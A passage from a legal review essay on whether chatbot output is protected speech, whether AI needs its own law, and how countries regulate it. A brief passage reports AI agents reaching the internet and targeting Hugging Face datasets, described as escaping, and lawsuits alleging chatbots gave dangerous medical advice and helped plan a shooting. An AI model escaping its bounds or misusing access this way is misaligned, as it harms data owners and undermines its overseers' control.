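Intent is also a problem in defamation law, where a public figure must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. In the symposium that Kaminski reviewed for Jotwell, Nina Brown argues that developers will almost never have that state of mind. Brown would treat a defamatory chatbot as a defective product, and ask whether its developer used bad data or failed to test it. Kaminski likes the idea but is unsure that the Supreme Court would accept it, given that the Court has recently insisted on proof of a speaker's state of mind. The law professor Mark Lemley, in Stanford Law School's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, suggests dropping the mental-state requirement in AI defamation cases.

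First Amendment law may reach this far partly because of its history. *From Gods to Google*, a 2025 feature in the Yale Law Journal, argues that many of the constitutional arguments companies use against regulation came from cases about religious speakers. If so, chatbots are hard to regulate in the United States in part because of court decisions that had nothing to do with computers.

### Whether chatbot output is speech

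The best-known American ruling so far on whether a chatbot's output is speech left the question open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and let most of the case go ahead. She also held that the app could count as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling is an excellent example for Kaminski and Jones because one judge gave the same system different legal identities for different purposes. The *Introduction* to an online study of the question identifies five competing scholarly frameworks that reach incompatible conclusions.

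The best argument for First Amendment protection relies on the rights of the audience, so it doesn't need a speaker. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, from the Washington think tank AEI, points out that Americans have a right to receive information as well as to speak. In *Lamont*, the Supreme Court protected their right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. On this view, a patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis has an interest in the answer whether or not anyone meant to give it. *The Listener's First Amendment* uses the same reasoning to explain an appeals court's refusal to hear a free speech claim for Blackie the Talking Cat. The court held that the cat had no rights, but it did not decide whether people who wanted to listen to him did.

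The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* replies that the leading cases about listeners involved people who wanted to hear other people. Even if a company stood between them, a human had decided what to express. Generative AI increasingly breaks that connection. Austin and Levy (2025) go further and argue that constitutional protection depends on how the algorithm works. A programmer who writes explicit rules knows what the program will express, but a developer who trains a model on data does not. Austin and Levy think that protecting the trained model's output would depart radically from the Constitution's history.

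People in this dispute also disagree about exceptionalism. Austin and Levy think something about how machine learning works requires different legal treatment. Defenders of protection cite a Supreme Court decision about video games, which held that the basic principles of free speech do not change when a new medium appears. The listener argument seems the stronger of the two for something like a medical answer, because people use chatbots to learn things. It applies less to a chatbot that acts as a companion or carries out tasks, where receiving information may be only a small part of the use.

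Whether AI output counts as speech has large consequences, though it would not settle every case. TechFreedom, which campaigns against much technology regulation, predicts in *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* that bans on AI companions for minors would face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, and fail it. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, also favours protection but would still let people sue over a chatbot's false and damaging statements about them. Courts are now hearing such arguments in cases about physical harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a claim that dangerous medical advice led a man to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes another lawsuit, in which a widow says ChatGPT helped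 a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

### What the approach cannot explain

Jones concedes that her approach makes normative claims difficult, though not impossible. A scholar can use it to describe how Judge Conway came to treat a chatbot as a product, without learning whether the judge should have done so. Jones also admits that it is poorly suited to discovering whether a technology caused a change, and she still sees a use for the five-step routine there. The approach also explains decisions more easily than it predicts them, a difficulty she does not discuss. If the justices had called the phone a container and Aereo a novelty, a historian could have found cultural reasons for those decisions too.

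In 2024, Kaminski and Jones claim more for the approach, saying that it yields concrete policy insights and can empower policymakers, who they think should start from values instead of technology. It could help an official who thinks that nobody can regulate chatbots until the Supreme Court has decided whether they speak. But the official still has to choose between values. Two officials could both follow the method and reach opposite conclusions about the mushroom if one cared most about open access to information and the other cared most about preventing poisonings.

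Kaminski's idea of the "imagined regulatory scene" behind a legal principle partly repairs the weakness about causes. Her account of the right to privacy shows how technology can upset such a scene. Before cameras were easy to use, someone who wanted a likeness of a stranger had to draw it, which took time and skill. Before the gossip press, there was little market for such pictures, and neighbours could shame anyone who spread private information. These obstacles protected people without any need for law. Once cameras and newspapers had weakened them, people had less protection under the same legal rules, and Warren and Brandeis argued for new law to restore it.

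Kaminski's account explains the history better than either the story that privacy lawyers tell or Jones's claim that Warren and Brandeis were anticipating a technology. It accounts for the camera's role as well as the newspapers'. It also revives much of Calo's original definition, including its balance of values, but Kaminski does not think that a disturbance to that balance dictates how the law responds. When copying files became easy, for example, copyright lawyers and free speech lawyers wanted different laws, though both were right about the technology. Copyright lawyers saw the loss of a useful obstacle to copying, while free speech lawyers saw that ordinary people could reach an audience.

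Kaminski lists objections to this kind of argument. It can be conservative, because it tends to assume that the law had struck a good balance before the technology arrived, and it may stop social norms from adapting. People may also picture different scenes when they think about the same technology. Bambauer's comparisons could illustrate this, since one judge might imagine the forager as a reader with a reference book and another as a patient with a doctor. Opponents can also ask why lawmakers should act against this technology when they left similar ones alone. People in helicopters, for example, could already photograph others over their garden fences. One answer, which Kaminski's discussion of drones suggests, is that helicopters are too expensive to charter for such photographs to be common, while drones are cheap enough.

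## What the argument means for AI-specific law

Lawyers who disagree about AI often repeat the debate over driverless cars that Jones began with. Some say AI is unprecedented and so needs its own legal regime, while others say it resembles things the law has dealt with before, so existing law is enough. Jones's argument supports neither conclusion, because both sides base a decision about the law on a fact about the technology without saying what the law should achieve.

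Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *Unsettled Law*, make a cautious version of the first argument. They point out that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and video, can do many tasks, learns from enormous amounts of data and is hard to interpret. They think lawmakers should therefore reconsider copyright, privacy, contract and several other areas, although they recommend no particular changes and accept that a technical difference does not automatically call for a legal one. Their most interesting argument concerns fair use, the American rule that excuses some unauthorised copying. If fair use covers AI companies, it would let them copy on a scale that no reader could. A person who copied every book they read would rarely get beyond a few thousand, whereas one well-known training dataset contains nearly 200,000 books.

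The comparison is striking, but what the law should do about it depends on what copyright is for. People who think it should secure authors' incomes will want to restrict the companies, while those who think it should spread knowledge could leave the companies alone and give readers more freedom. Atkinson and Morrison leave a similar gap when they write that people did not want a right to be forgotten until storage became cheap and reliable. This does not explain why Americans did not get the right, since storage became cheap in the United States too.

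Courts sometimes reason in the opposite direction. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) cites *Maryland v. King*, in which the US Supreme Court dismissed concerns about DNA tests by mouth swab because it saw them as the "21st-century equivalent" of fingerprinting. Even if the comparison is good, it does not show that the police should collect either DNA or fingerprints. Lawmakers may also have good reasons to regulate a technology that nobody considers new. Americans had been driving for more than half a century before federal rules required seat belts in new cars.

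Crootof and Ard object both to assuming that a new technology is exceptional and to assuming that it is not. They argue that scholars who study one technology at a time do not notice that the same questions recur. They would start with legal uncertainty, which they divide into three kinds. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen job applications. Application uncertainty is doubt about whether a ban on discrimination covers software that nobody designed to consider race or sex. Normative uncertainty arises if the ban applies but may still fail in its purpose because applicants cannot find out why they were rejected. Institutional uncertainty is doubt about who should decide, such as a court or an employment agency. A personality test on paper could raise all three, so lawyers can address these questions without first establishing that AI is exceptional.

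They also define technology more narrowly than Jones does, as tools and techniques that extend human capability, excluding legal and social systems. Their criticism of exceptionalism therefore does not depend on her wider definition.

Lawmakers then have to choose between a permissive and a precautionary approach. Crootof and Ard emphasise that this choice decides who has to fight for a change in the rules. The people a technology harms must organise against it if lawmakers allow it by default, while the companies that profit from it must organise if lawmakers restrict it by default. Organising is usually easier for a few companies with a great deal at stake than for a scattered public.

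### The case for leaving AI to general law

Dickinson makes the fullest recent case for restraint in *Law Proofing the Future*. Like Jones, he doubts that new technologies are exceptional and starts with the printing press, but he argues that the authorities overreacted to it. The Catholic Church first praised printing as a "divine art" and then, after Protestants had used it effectively, required papal approval for new books. Dickinson tells a similar story about elevators. American courts already applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to elevator accidents, but legislators added detailed rules about ropes, brakes and operators. In 1919 New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and some women complained that the law's real purpose was to give their jobs to men.

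Dickinson concludes that the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case, should govern AI. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes. "Harm is still harm." On its own, this repeats the argument from familiarity and shows only that judges would have rules to choose from. His own example shows the difficulty. A self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle, and investigators can't tell whether the code, the training data or some interaction between systems caused the crash.

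Under existing law, judges could leave the injured person without compensation, since nobody has proved fault. They could make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault, or presume that it was careless and let it prove otherwise. They could also compare the car's record with the average harm that human and machine drivers cause. Dickinson declines to choose among these options. But the choice determines who pays for the crash, so calling the problem familiar leaves its hardest part unresolved.

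Dickinson's case is stronger where it depends on the weaknesses of legislatures and agencies. He takes one premise from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge a central planner needs is scattered among many people. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to know how much risk people in different places will accept and what they would give up for more safety. Researchers still disagree about the effects of moderate drinking after a century of interest, so he sees little hope of wise laws about generative AI now.

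He also fears regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules that should restrain them. California's legislators rushed a privacy law through in 2018 to head off a ballot initiative, relied partly on language from industry lobbyists, and imposed costs that large companies could bear more easily than small ones. Dickinson grants that the law expanded people's rights. His remaining premise is ossification, in which agencies find rules so hard to update that the rules outlast the conditions that prompted them.

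These are good reasons for caution whether or not AI is new, but they do not all favour courts. A jury deciding whether a car's design was reasonable also has to weigh safety against convenience, and it sees only one crash. Ossification is mainly a problem for detailed rules, as Dickinson recognises when he contrasts a speed limit with a ban on driving unreasonably fast. Legislators can put a flexible standard into a law about AI, as Colorado's did in 2024 when they required AI developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Some of the general law Dickinson relies on also began as legislation, such as the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which he would use against deceptive websites.

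Dickinson and Jones disagree more deeply about timing. He wants innovation to go ahead by default and the law to respond once an innovation harms someone. Jones argues that law is involved from the start, because "a great deal of legal work shapes technology". Copyright, contract and liability rules already affect what companies build, so a legislature that waits is choosing to keep the existing rules.

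Not everyone has agreed that innovation deserves a presumption in its favour. Jones describes how Noah Webster set out to write an American dictionary in 1800, when many politicians associated innovation with the chaos of the French Revolution. Webster defended himself by insisting, "I did not innovate, but reject innovation."

### Exceptionalism as an excuse

Companies can also use AI's supposed novelty to avoid duties they already have. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that the label "AI" covers so many different systems that developers can more easily present ordinary failures as the behaviour of an unprecedented entity. In their example, from July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents reached the internet and targeted datasets on Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. In their view, talk of unpredictable "rogue" agents distracted people from OpenAI's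 security failures, which existing rules on corporate responsibility and cybersecurity could have addressed.

Air Canada made a similar excuse in a case they cite as an example of existing law being applied. A customer had relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

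Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they argue that policy for "AI" must fail because the word refers to no unified class of technologies. Traffic laws cover both bicycles and lorries, and legislators can define a broad category for a particular purpose. Their warning matters most for the design of AI-specific law. A special regime could leave people with less protection than before if it replaced general duties, but not if it added to them. They favour the second approach, with regulators enforcing existing law on negligence, consumer protection and copyright, and legislators writing narrower new laws that can change with the technology. Their model is the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on the ozone layer, under which expert panels regularly reassessed the science and proposed amendments.

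### The cross-country test applied to AI

Jones did not apply her historical test to AI legislation, but there are now enough laws for a first attempt. If the capabilities of AI systems dictated the law, countries with access to similar systems should be adopting similar rules. So far, their rules have little in common except that they cover AI.

Countries differ even in how they define AI. Luccioni and LaCroix report that South Korea and Kazakhstan define it by its ability to imitate human thinking, while the European Union and the United States emphasise its autonomy and its power to make predictions and decisions. Since August 2026 the European Union has required AI providers to mark the content their systems generate. Britain passed a law against AI models that produce child sexual abuse material. Canada's proposed AI act failed after critics objected that it regulated "high-impact systems"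 without defining them, so Canadians still depend mainly on ordinary law, as the airline's customer did. Within the United States, rules vary even on the same subject. Dickinson lists a New York City law that requires employers to have an AI hiring tool audited for bias before they use it, and an Illinois law that prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment.

Laws about the most powerful models vary too. In 2023 an American executive order imposed reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. President Trump revoked it in 2025. California's SB 53, passed later that year, uses the same threshold to identify frontier developers, and requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if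 it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. The amount of computation used to train a model does not determine where legislators should set the threshold.

As with Jones's five technologies, the variation shows that lawmakers had a choice, but AI may still be one cause of the new laws. Federal and state legislators in the United States introduced about a thousand AI-related bills in the first four months of 2025, and they almost certainly would not have done so without the recent progress in AI. Legislators also copy one another. California probably took its threshold from the executive order, so the match between them is little evidence of what AI requires. An exceptionalist could add that it is too early for this test, since some of Jones's histories cover a century or more.

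A Nevada law shows what can go wrong when lawmakers define a technology by one product. As Calo told Hendrix, Google approached the state around 2010 and offered it the chance to lead the country in driverless cars. Nevada modelled its law on Google's car. The law treated a car as driverless whenever a computer did what a driver would otherwise do. Luxury carmakers noticed that their customers' adaptive cruise control and self-parking systems fitted the definition, so ordinary cars with these features would have needed a special licence plate and a $10 million bond. Nevada repealed the law within a year and started again.

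Another badly fitting definition took much longer to correct. In 1986 Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to punish people who broke into government systems. A decade later it extended the law to practically every computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors and employers could then argue that checking personal email at work against company policy was an offence. Dickinson uses the act to warn against laws written for one technology, and notes that the Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021. The act put millions of people at risk, most of whom had no idea, whereas the carmakers threatened by Nevada's mistake had lawyers and a clear interest in repeal. This difference fits Crootof and Ard's view that the affected group's political power influences whether lawmakers correct their mistakes.

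### Dangerous capabilities

The best argument for AI-specific law does not depend on AI being unprecedented. If AI systems become able to help people kill on a large scale or disable essential services, every legal system will have to respond, whatever its culture. Lawsuits are a poor way to prevent such harm. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of liability stops growing once the possible damage exceeds that amount. Victims may be unable to prove which AI system was responsible, and Dickinson's swerving car shows how hard this can be even after a single crash. Compensation also cannot help people who have died. These problems favour risk regulation, which makes developers take precautions in advance.

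Luccioni and LaCroix regard much of the talk about catastrophe as marketing, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Companies may well benefit from such warnings, but the warnings could still be true. The Hugging Face incident supports the argument from danger as much as theirs. Even if an ordinary security lapse caused it, the consequences of such a lapse grow as agents become able to do more once they escape.

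Dickinson's history of printing gives a reason to be careful with this argument. The English Crown also decided that punishment after the event came too late, because by the time officials caught whoever wrote a seditious pamphlet, many copies were in circulation. It therefore licensed printers and made them submit books to censors. The Crown was right about the timing, but it mostly wanted to prevent criticism of itself. A government that wants to control AI in advance should have to show both that the harm is real and serious and that lawsuits would come too late.

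Jones could accept that a dangerous capability is a reason to pass a law and still deny that it determines which law legislators choose. Legislators who agree that AI could help attackers shut down a power grid might license developers, require outside testing, make companies buy insurance, or spend money on protecting the grid. Their choice would depend on how much they value open research, how much they trust their agencies, and who they think should bear the cost.

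Technical facts can still rule out some of these choices. For example, once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, ordering the developer to switch it off will not stop the downloaded copies from running. The more damage a system can do, and the harder it is to recall, the fewer workable laws remain. In an extreme case, only one might remain, and exceptionalism would be close to true in practice. Jones's histories do not rule this out, since none of them concerns a technology that is so dangerous and hard to recall.
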